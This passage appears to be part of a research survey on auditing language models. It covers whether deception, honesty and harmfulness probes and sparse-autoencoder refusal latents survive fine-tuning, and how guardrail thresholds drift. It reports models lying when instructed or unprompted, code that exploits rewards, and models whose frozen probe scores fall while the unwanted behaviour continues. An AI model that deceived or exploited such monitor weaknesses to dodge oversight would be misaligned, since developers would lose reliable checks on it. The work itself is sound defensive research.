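Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that "honest" and "dishonest" activations became easier to separate after fine-tuning. The study used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated the activations with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, the AUROC was 1.000 in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth.

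The honesty feature may only appear to have survived and become clearer, because the comparison changed. Before fine-tuning, both sets of activations came from the same model. Afterwards they came from two different copies, so a probe could succeed by detecting which copy they came from. To test this, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes also distinguished these copies almost perfectly (0.99 to 1.00), from the first layer onwards.

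The direction separating the control copies had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.05 with the honesty direction. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the honesty signal is mostly separate from the traces that any fine-tuning leaves. The evidence is weak because each pair of copies may differ along its own direction.

The tests on new questions raise the same doubt. In four of the five models, the honesty probe also worked on exam questions from MMLU, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. On reworded TruthfulQA questions, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but then the probe should also have failed on MMLU. The original computing environment was lost, so the copies in the rewording test may have been trained with different settings. If the probe had learned to recognise the original copies, it could have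 failed because the copies were new.

Even without this problem, higher separability wouldn't show that the original feature survived. Suppose true and false answers differ slightly along one axis before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then erases that difference and shifts every activation in one copy a long way along another axis. A newly trained probe separates the two copies perfectly, so AUROC rises even though the original feature is gone. All of Zolfaghari's probes were newly trained, and steering with the honesty direction had small, irregular effects. A better test of survival would take the probe trained before fine-tuning and check whether it still separates true from false statements within the wrong-answer copy.

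Zolfaghari also distinguishes this kind of training from teaching a model to lie. A model that learns to give wrong answers doesn't have to keep a representation of the right ones.

### One deception feature or several

It is unclear whether models have a single honesty feature that an auditor could track. Natarajan and colleagues looked for representations of the intent to deceive in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and trained a probe to tell which prompt it had been given. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own answers.

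The general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe found reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, though this figure is optimistic because the choice was based on the test results. On one set of lies told under pressure, the general probe did worse than chance (0.374), while the best specialised probe reached 0.697.

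The specialised probes for the 16 types of deception fell into four groups by how similarly they scored the answers, so the types did not correspond to 16 separate features. In one group of six, which included the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, the average correlation between scores was 0.85. In another group of six, which included those for bluffs and outright lies, it was only 0.53. The choice of system prompts explained 71% of the variation in how well probes worked, compared with about 3% each for the layer and the set of facts. If an auditor rewrites the prompts between checkpoints, the new probe may therefore detect a different kind of deception, and treating it as the old one would be an identity switch.

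Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct told when instructed to with lies it told unprompted when a scenario gave it a reason to deceive. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, about as close as Joad and colleagues' refusal directions were to each other. A probe fitted to spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, and the best probe fitted to instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. However, a probe fitted to instructed deception that also had to name the type of deception found only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions.

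Steering had the opposite asymmetry. On a 100-point scale, adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score on the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it only to 46. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate. An audit should therefore track both the feature that best detects lies and the feature that best produces them, since they may differ.

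Ying and colleagues argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. A single probe trained on every kind of truth and lying they tested worked on all of them. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, a new probe trained on one kind still worked on that kind but did little better than chance on the others. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident. Fine-tuning could therefore remove the specific directions that affect the model's answers but leave a general direction that a probe can still read and the model never used.

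There is some evidence of this difference after reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Taufeeque and colleagues, who refitted probes to models trained on programming tasks. A probe for the task itself could still separate honest code from code that exploited the reward, but probes for deception in general did much worse.

### Following deception through fine-tuning

Neither Natarajan and colleagues nor Luikham compared checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the different kinds of deception they found would change together under fine-tuning. Du, Li and colleagues compared checkpoints, as did Bottman and Oblomkov, but the directions they studied represent whether a claim is true, not whether the model intends to deceive. None of these researchers tracked individual SAE latents for honesty across checkpoints.

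A frozen probe can't replace that test because it could keep working while the latents behind it changed. For example, one latent might fire on all lies before fine-tuning, and separate latents for fabrication and omission might replace it afterwards. If both pointed partly along the old direction, the probe would still detect both kinds of lie. Luikham's scenarios would suit a test for this split because they label fabrication and omission separately. An auditor could record which latents fire on each kind of lie before and after fine-tuning, run a null step for comparison, and remove the matched latents to check whether the model lies less.

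## Whether a surviving readout still works as a safety check

Developers also run probes alongside deployed models to flag harmful requests. A high AUROC is the usual evidence that such a probe survived an update, but AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, and the same threshold can flag a very different set of requests after an update.

### Same ranking, different decisions

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on harmless requests and 3 on harmful ones. AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but the share of requests flagged at that threshold does. Raising every score by 1 increases the share of harmless requests flagged to 9%, while lowering every score by 1 reduces the share of harmful requests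 flagged to 37%.

After both updates, the old direction still separates the requests, and moving the threshold by 1 restores the old decisions, so someone studying representations would say that the readout survived. An operator who left the threshold alone would say that the guardrail had failed. "The probe survived" is therefore ambiguous on its own, because it could mean that the direction still separates the requests or that the old threshold still works. In the 138-model study and the bluffing study, real frozen probes often kept a high AUROC while making many more wrong decisions.

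A wider spread of scores can raise the false-positive rate, just as a shift can. If the harmless scores keep their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grows to 1.3, the threshold flags 3.7% of them. A shift also increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. Raising every score by 1 multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by nine and a 5% rate by five.

### When a monitor counts as stale

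Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, judged frozen probes mainly by how well they ranked examples. The study tested probes for four properties at six layers in two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. A probe has a "big drop" if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" if it ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim call a probe stale if either happens.

The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model:

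| Update | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57.1% of all comparisons, against 35.9% for harmfulness probes and 7.9% for the probes Duan calls refusal-compliance. That name is misleading, because those probes separate unsafe prompts from safe prompts that look unsafe, using labels that describe the prompt and not the model's answer. Their stability is therefore evidence about recognising harm, and an auditor would be wrong to cite it as evidence about refusal.

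New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested, so the information had mostly survived. Duan also found a repair, called realignment, that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map A from the new activations x′ to the old ones, and applies the old probe to Ax′. Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111 by a lenient criterion, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. Harmfulness and personal-information probes recovered almost completely.

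If the old probe works after realignment, the information is still present in a linear form, but possibly along a different direction. A refit probe that works shows the same thing. If w is the old probe's weights, x and x′ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and A is the least-squares map from x′ to x, then w · Ax′ is the best linear prediction of the old score w · x from x′. Realigning is therefore equivalent to training a new probe to imitate the old one.

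AUROC can also understate a loss at the low false-positive rates that matter most for a safety check. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. This measure uses a threshold chosen to give a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model, so it still doesn't show how well the original threshold would perform.

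### Frozen thresholds after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured the original threshold directly. They trained harmfulness probes on one published model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the model's successor. They did this for 16 updates, using a second dataset for two of them, which makes 18 cases. A guardrail "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half. Ten cases failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. The table gives five of them:

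| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

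In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is an average of the ratios from many random divisions of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cases, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The last row closely resembles the invented example in which every score fell by 1. It is the only case that failed open, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

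The results are less alarming when the model being updated is already a chat model. In the four updates that moved OLMo 2 or Tulu 3 from one post-training stage to the next after SFT, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Nine of the ten cases that started from a base model failed closed. But in eight of the ten, Shire and Kim gave the updated chat model raw text without a chat template, and in another the input changed from raw text to a chat template along with the weights. The input format, rather than the kind of update, could therefore explain the difference.

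Safety training seems to move the threshold more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. The errors were largest at 25 steps, so longer training didn't make them worse. Each recipe had only one run per training length, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model to strengthen its refusals should expect to recheck the guardrail, even if the model itself has become safer.

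### Checking and re-setting the threshold

An operator can detect most of these failures without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold T and scoring them again after the update. If their mean and standard deviation were μ and σ before the update and are μ′ and σ′ afterwards, Shire and Kim estimate the change in the false-positive rate as

P(Z ≥ (T − μ′)/σ′) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ)/σ)

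where Z is a standard normal variable. In the invented example with every score raised by 1, this is 9.2% / 1%, or about 9. The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

They tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 91.8% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 1.9% of the combinations in which the rate had changed that much. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold did about as well as the formula (it flagged 93.6% and cleared 88.6%), so an operator may not need the formula. However, Shire and Kim found that checks of this kind can miss a deliberate change confined to one category of harm.

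The operator can fix this just as simply, by setting a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts under the updated model. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report doing this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This fix works only if the stored prompts resemble the harmless requests the guardrail will receive.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its earlier level or exceeded it. These nine cases don't include the update that failed open, where lost detection was the main problem.

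Realignment is a poor substitute for re-setting the threshold. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 cases, nine of which used their own fine-tuned models. With a regularised least-squares map, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations, it was off by that much in 13. The realigned probes still ranked prompts well, so they would have passed an AUROC test.

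### Probes built on relative positions

Another approach is to give the probe inputs that change less between models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replace each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. They usually join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to choose a layer.

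Rotating the activation and the anchors together doesn't change the angles between them. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. A 90-degree rotation moves the activation to (−4, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the cosines stay the same. A probe on the angles would therefore keep working after the harmless rotation that breaks a frozen probe on the activations.

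Bakker and Louizos tested this on probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes, before and after fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on refusals. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC, in points out of 100, across four fine-tuning recipes:

| Probe | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, one layer | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.8 to −8.1 |
| Angles, one layer | −4.0 to −7.4 | −6.5 to −13.0 |
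| Angles, six layers joined | −3.3 to −4.2 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The probes that used angles from six layers joined together clearly did best, possibly because they used several layers. An ordinary probe fitted to all six layers at once would therefore be a fairer comparison than the average of six single-layer probes. The fact that angles ignore rotations probably doesn't explain the result, because these probes kept the anchors' activations from the original model, so a rotation would have changed the angles. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model would cancel a rotation, but it gave similar or worse results for the joined layers.

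The ordinary probes also did worse here than Duan's results would suggest, though both studies used the XSTest prompts and included Qwen2.5 7B. In Duan's study, big drops for this property affected at most 12% of the fine-tuned comparisons, even if all of those drops came from fine-tuning. An auditor shouldn't conclude from one study that a probe for unsafe prompts won't go stale.

Relative positions can also make a probe usable on an unrelated model. Probes that predicted whether a model's answer to a BeaverTails prompt was unsafe had an average AUROC of 94.9 when trained and tested on the same model, and the best transferred probes averaged 86.4. But transfer sometimes failed. A transferred probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 78.7. Failure to transfer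 is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Trait directions as predictors of behaviour

A monitor can instead try to predict how a checkpoint will behave. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Their method has three steps:

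1. Before fine-tuning, they compute a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting system prompts that encourage the trait with ones that oppose it.
2. At each checkpoint, they average the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average has moved along each direction.
3. A regression model, fitted on other fine-tuning runs, turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

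They tested it on 468 checkpoints of four models, fine-tuned on datasets that the regression had not used. By actual behaviour, 217 checkpoints were above the 6% line. The comparison included a frozen SAE trained on each original model:

| Inputs to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
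| Frozen SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. The SAE result is much weaker evidence against SAEs in general. This SAE had only 256 latents for activations of about 4,000 numbers, and training took a few seconds. Nghiem and colleagues also encoded the average activation instead of averaging the latents' strengths on each prompt, which can hide a latent that fires rarely. If a latent's score is 5 on one prompt and −1 on nine others, its average strength is 0.5, but its score on the average activation is −0.4, so it doesn't fire.

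The monitor's success doesn't show that honesty or harmlessness features were lost either, because the monitor doesn't test whether a checkpoint can distinguish true from false or harmful from harmless. The seven directions overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating them as separate probes for seven behaviours. Movement along the directions isn't a sign of danger by itself. Llama fine-tuned on harmless advice about extreme sports moved 72% as far as Llama fine-tuned on dangerous advice, but it gave almost no misaligned answers.

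Like a guardrail probe's threshold, the monitor's threshold transfers poorly to new settings. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. When they applied a monitor calibrated on the four smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC was 0.83 and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. The monitor also usually gives no advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour became dangerous, and in four it raised the alarm later.

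### Matching the test to the claim

The right test depends on what the auditor wants to say has survived:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests | Ranking by a refit probe on new requests |
| The old direction still carries that distinction | Ranking by the frozen probe |
| The guardrail still flags about 1% of harmless requests | Original threshold on stored harmless prompts |
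| The guardrail still catches harmful requests | Original threshold on labelled harmful prompts from each category |
| The model still refuses or answers honestly | The model's own answers |

If the original threshold fails but the frozen probe still ranks requests well, the operator should choose a new threshold and measure detection again. If the frozen probe ranks them badly but a refit probe succeeds, the information is present and the guardrail needs a new or realigned probe. If both fail, the model may have lost the distinction, though it could survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

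None of these results can replace a behavioural test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to lower a frozen probe's score, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and a newly fitted probe can still detect the property. A behavioural test can't show why the model refuses, so an auditor also needs the removal test to claim that the old feature still causes the refusal.

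## Which identity errors each method makes

Each method of following a feature is prone to different errors. In the table below, a merger means that a method records two features as one at the same checkpoint, and a missed feature is one that the model has but the method never records. (In the older list of errors that Luiten and colleagues adopt, "merger" means an identity switch.)

| Method | Identity switches | Fragmentation | Mergers | Missed features | Control that exposes the errors |
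|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-started SAEs | Common: the number continues even if the meaning changes | Rare, unless a feature moves to another latent | One latent takes over another's inputs under its old number | New or rare features may get no latent | Comparison with the first checkpoint's activations; null step |
| Activation matching | Look-alikes that fire together on the test set | Common: retraining, splits and strict thresholds break tracks | The larger latent keeps its track and the smaller counts as dead | Latents that rarely fire on the test text | Null step; prompts that separate look-alikes |
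| Transport plans | A vanished latent's mass must still go somewhere | Rare for clean splits | Visible as fractions, but blurring can imitate them | A rare latent barely affects the total cost | Self-comparison; the cost of each fraction |
| Frozen SAEs | A latent starts firing on different inputs | A rotated feature leaves its latent silent | Two features can activate one old latent | New directions outside the dictionary | Reconstruction error; activations on labelled prompts |
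| Crosscoders | One latent can have unrelated directions in the two models | One concept gets a separate latent for each model | Mostly in variants with block-sized units | Small changes from narrow fine-tuning | Latent scaling; cosine between the two directions |
| Interventions | A different direction has the same effect | A backup or a low dose hides a working feature | Features with equal effects count as one | Features that the model represents but doesn't use | Random directions; several doses; joint removal |
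| Frozen probes | Another feature lines up with the old direction | A rotation or shifted threshold breaks the probe | One score combines two features | Anything without labels | Refit probe; threshold check on stored prompts |
| Refit probes | Common: the probe finds a new feature | Rare | One score combines two features | Anything without labels, or not linearly readable | Frozen probe; score comparison within each class; intervention |

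### The less obvious entries

Warm-started SAEs and activation matching tend to make opposite mistakes. Tracking a feature by its index in a warm-started SAE always counts it as the same feature, even when it has become a different one. Activation matching can lose a feature when only the dictionary has changed. An auditor who uses both methods should look closely at any checkpoint where activation matching fails for a feature that is still tracked by index.

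A frozen SAE can make identity errors even when the model's activations change harmlessly. Chopra argues that any change in its latents must reflect a real change in the model, because the SAE itself stays fixed, but a harmless rotation is also a real change. In the earlier toy case, a rotation moved "harmful requests" onto the old "chemistry" direction. A frozen SAE's chemistry latent would then fire on harmful requests, and its harmfulness latent would no longer follow harmfulness. The rotation would therefore cause both an identity switch and a fragmentation, and the SAE might still reconstruct the activations well.

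In a transport plan, a latent that has vanished is hard to tell from one that has split many ways, since both have high-cost matches. Suvorikova and colleagues define the share of a latent's mass that goes to partners within a given cost, and an auditor can compute this share at several cost limits. After the even five-way split above, the share is 0 at a limit of 1 and 100% at a limit of 1.2. If the latent vanished and nothing in the new dictionary fires with it, the share stays at 0 until the limit reaches 2.

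A refit probe can make a lost feature appear to have survived, because it can use any difference that separates the two sets of prompts. Suppose fine-tuning erases the harmfulness feature but leaves a feature for violent topics, and most of the harmful test requests are violent. The new probe will score well by detecting violence, even though the harmfulness feature is gone.

Comparing the old and new probes' scores across all prompts may not reveal whether the probes measure the same feature. Suppose each probe gives harmful requests an average score of 10 and harmless ones an average of 0, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The correlation between their scores is 25/26, or 0.96, only because both probes separate the two groups. Among the harmful requests alone, the correlation is 0. The auditor should compare scores within each group. To estimate how much correlation to expect,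 the auditor can fit two probes to different halves of the data on the unchanged model.

### Comparing an unchanged model with itself

Nobody can replace the table's "common" and "rare" with measured rates, because no list of a real model's true features exists. The easiest substitute is to extend the null step to a chain. The auditor trains a series of SAEs as in the real audit, but on the same model every time, so every birth or death the method reports is an error. The data for *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* include such chains, each seven steps long, with three seeds at each of four layers. A chain shows how errors accumulate, which a single null step can't. It can also reveal identity switches if the auditor compares the last latent with the first on the same prompts, because the model's activations are identical throughout.

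Errors can be frequent even with careful matching. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) describes three SAEs trained on one transformer for health records, with latents matched by direction, activations and descriptions. Of 18,802 latents that fired at least 100 times, 53% had a counterpart in at least one other SAE, and only 37% belonged to groups found in all three. If the SAEs had come from three checkpoints, most latents would have seemed to appear or disappear. Among latents for medical events, 67% belonged to such groups. Because error rates differ between kinds of latent, an auditor needs the rate for latents like the refusal latent.

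The auditor should also use the same similarity measure in the null chain as in the audit. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that longer training brought the directions of separately trained SAEs closer together, while agreement between their activations and effects lagged behind.

A method can pass a null test and still be unable to detect a loss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions or firing patterns they had fixed, or nearly fixed, at random. These scored about as well as ordinary SAEs for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If an auditor used the same fixed random directions at every checkpoint, each latent would have a cosine of 1 with its predecessor, however much the model changed. Auditors therefore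 also need a test in which something really changes.

### Planting a feature

To create a known change, researchers fine-tune a model to do something new, such as believe false facts about baking. An auditor can turn this into a known loss by treating the fine-tuned model as the earlier checkpoint and the original as the later one. If a method then reports that the baking belief survived, it has tracked the wrong feature. Training the belief away would be a less reliable test, because further training can suppress a behaviour and leave its feature intact, as DPO did with GPT-2's toxic vectors.

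The original model must really lack the feature, which an auditor can check by steering that model too, as Kassem and colleagues did.

Planted features may also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports readable traces of the training objective in 33 altered models, even on seemingly unrelated text, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues measured how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give small OLMo and Gemma models one of three habits: believing false baking facts, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

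Four techniques for reading the habits from the activations still varied greatly in how well they worked. Habits were often harder to read when Szablewski and colleagues built them into a rerun of OLMo's own preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to read in models trained on the answers of another altered model. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the main results omit them. An auditor who tests a tracking method on one easy planted feature could therefore greatly overestimate how well the method works.

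The altered model should also keep its general abilities. *How to train your model organism* (2026) makes this a requirement and notes that the original sleeper-agent work did not report general chat ability.

A planted behaviour can test whether a method detects a change, but not whether each of its matches is right, because even when the behaviour is realistic, we don't know in advance which latents should represent it. The sleeper agent's behaviour, for example, involved at least ten latents.

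### Artificial activations with known features

With synthetic data, the researcher knows every feature because they choose the feature directions themselves. They decide which directions are active on each example, add those up to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on the results. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) did this with 256 features in 64 dimensions. It counted a feature as recovered if the feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95.

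None of 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features. Across the ten settings tested, the average share of features recovered ranged from 0 to 3.6%, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. Doubling the training time at one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimizer, recovered on average at most 4.6% of the features at any setting.

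The criterion is strict, but loosening it doesn't change the result much. At the best of the ten settings, about 34 of the 256 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. A more important limitation is that Plascencia tested only plain SAEs, which penalise the summed strength of the latents.

Which features an SAE recovers depends on the type of SAE and how common each feature is. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A refusal feature that is rarely active in the SAE's training text is therefore among the most likely to have no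 latent, and the auditor may be tracking a latent that doesn't correspond to any one feature.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features, some correlated and many arranged in hierarchies. The latents of the best SAEs detected their closest features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. An auditor who knows which property to look for should therefore use a labelled probe alongside any SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that their features are linear by construction and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the geometry more realistic by using directions from an SAE trained on Gemma 3 270M.

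These benchmarks simulate one model, so they test detection but not tracking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* includes a benchmark with known correspondences between two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, and applied a random transformation to the second model's directions. Labelling a shared concept as exclusive is a fragmentation error, while missing an exclusive concept could hide a loss. Their crosscoder with reserved latents found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it also generally mislabelled more latents as exclusive.

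*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) studies how networks forget during continued training, using a simplified model with known features. In real networks, it tracks features with a crosscoder but warns against treating the crosscoder's latents as ground truth. An auditor could build on these designs by making known features drift, split and vanish over a series of artificial checkpoints, then measuring association precision and recall for the methods in the table that track latents.

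### One refusal latent over 20 checkpoints

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An auditor follows refusal latent 4,217 from the original chat model through 20 fine-tuned checkpoints, training a new SAE for each one and matching latents by their activations. Each match has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and after a wrong match the auditor never returns to the original feature.

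An auditor could wrongly report that a feature survived because its track is unbroken after 20 matches. If each match has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To raise that to 95%, each match would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Using every fourth checkpoint would leave five matches and a 77% chance that all are right, provided that matches stayed as accurate over the longer gaps.

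The auditor then makes an anchor comparison, which checks the last latent in the track directly against latent 4,217 in the original model, using the same prompts. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to know how often the right latent passes and how often a wrong one does. A null step supplies the first rate. The auditor retrains the SAE 20 times on the original model, and in 18 of the new dictionaries latent 4,217 has a counterpart that passes, so the rate is 90%. (Fine-tuning may alter a surviving feature too, so the real rate is probably lower.) For the second rate, the auditor compares latent 4,217 with other latents in the original dictionary that respond to harmful requests, and 10% of them pass. If the last latent passes, the chance that the track is right becomes

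0.358 × 0.9 / (0.358 × 0.9 + 0.642 × 0.1) = 0.83

Finally, the auditor removes the last latent from the final checkpoint to see whether refusals stop. Suppose they stop for 80% of correct tracks, and for 40% of switched tracks that passed the anchor comparison. The second figure is high because a look-alike that fires on the same requests may also affect refusals. The table shows how the evidence changes the chance that the track is still on the original feature, and what would happen if latent 4,217 had reappeared in only 10 of the 20 null steps:

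| Evidence | Reappears in 18 of 20 null steps | Reappears in 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain only | 36% | 36% |
| Anchor comparison passes | 83% | 74% |
| Anchor comparison passes and removal stops refusals | 91% | 85% |
| Anchor comparison passes but removal doesn't stop refusals | 63% | 48% |
| Anchor comparison fails | 6% | 24% |

The null step matters most when the anchor comparison fails. If the latent nearly always reappears after retraining, the track has almost certainly switched, but if it reappears half the time, retraining could easily have caused the failure.

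If a track switches to a different feature, the original feature may still exist. The auditor should search the final dictionary for a counterpart to latent 4,217, train more SAEs if the search finds none, and run labelled probes before reporting a loss. If removing the tracked feature doesn't stop refusals, the track may still be right, because the model may have another mechanism that produces them.

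### Which error should count for more

For a safety feature, an auditor should usually give more weight to false reassurance than to false alarms. Further tests can correct a false alarm, but false reassurance ends the investigation, and the developer may release a model without a safeguard that everyone believes it has. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly argue that missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging too many. Luiten and colleagues make a comparable distinction for object tracking. A system that predicts a pedestrian's next movement must not mix up two people's tracks, but it can tolerate breaks in one person's track.

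How much doubt an auditor should accept depends on how harmful each error is. If a false alarm does harm A and false reassurance does harm R, raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when the chance that the feature was lost exceeds A/(A + R). If false reassurance is 20 times as harmful, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the example, a 9% chance remains that the track is wrong even after the anchor comparison and the removal test both succeed. If the original feature was lost in half of those cases, the chance of a loss is 4.5%, just below the cutoff.

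However, a false alarm might lead a developer to do unnecessary safety training, which can make a model refuse more harmless requests, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found with Mistral. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an auditor who checked all 16,384 latents in a dictionary would also get about 1,600 false alarms, and could easily miss a real loss among them. A low cutoff is practical only for a short list of features chosen in advance.

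Averaging association precision over the whole dictionary gives a safety feature almost no weight. Suppose an audit follows 1,000 features through 21 checkpoints, and its only mistake is to continue the refusal feature's track on a new feature after the refusal feature vanishes halfway through. Association precision is about 0.5 for that track and 1 for the other 999, so the average is 0.9995. If the SAE has no latent for refusal, the average doesn't include that feature. The auditor should therefore list the safety features before the audit begins and report each one's result separately, including any that the method could not find at the first checkpoint.
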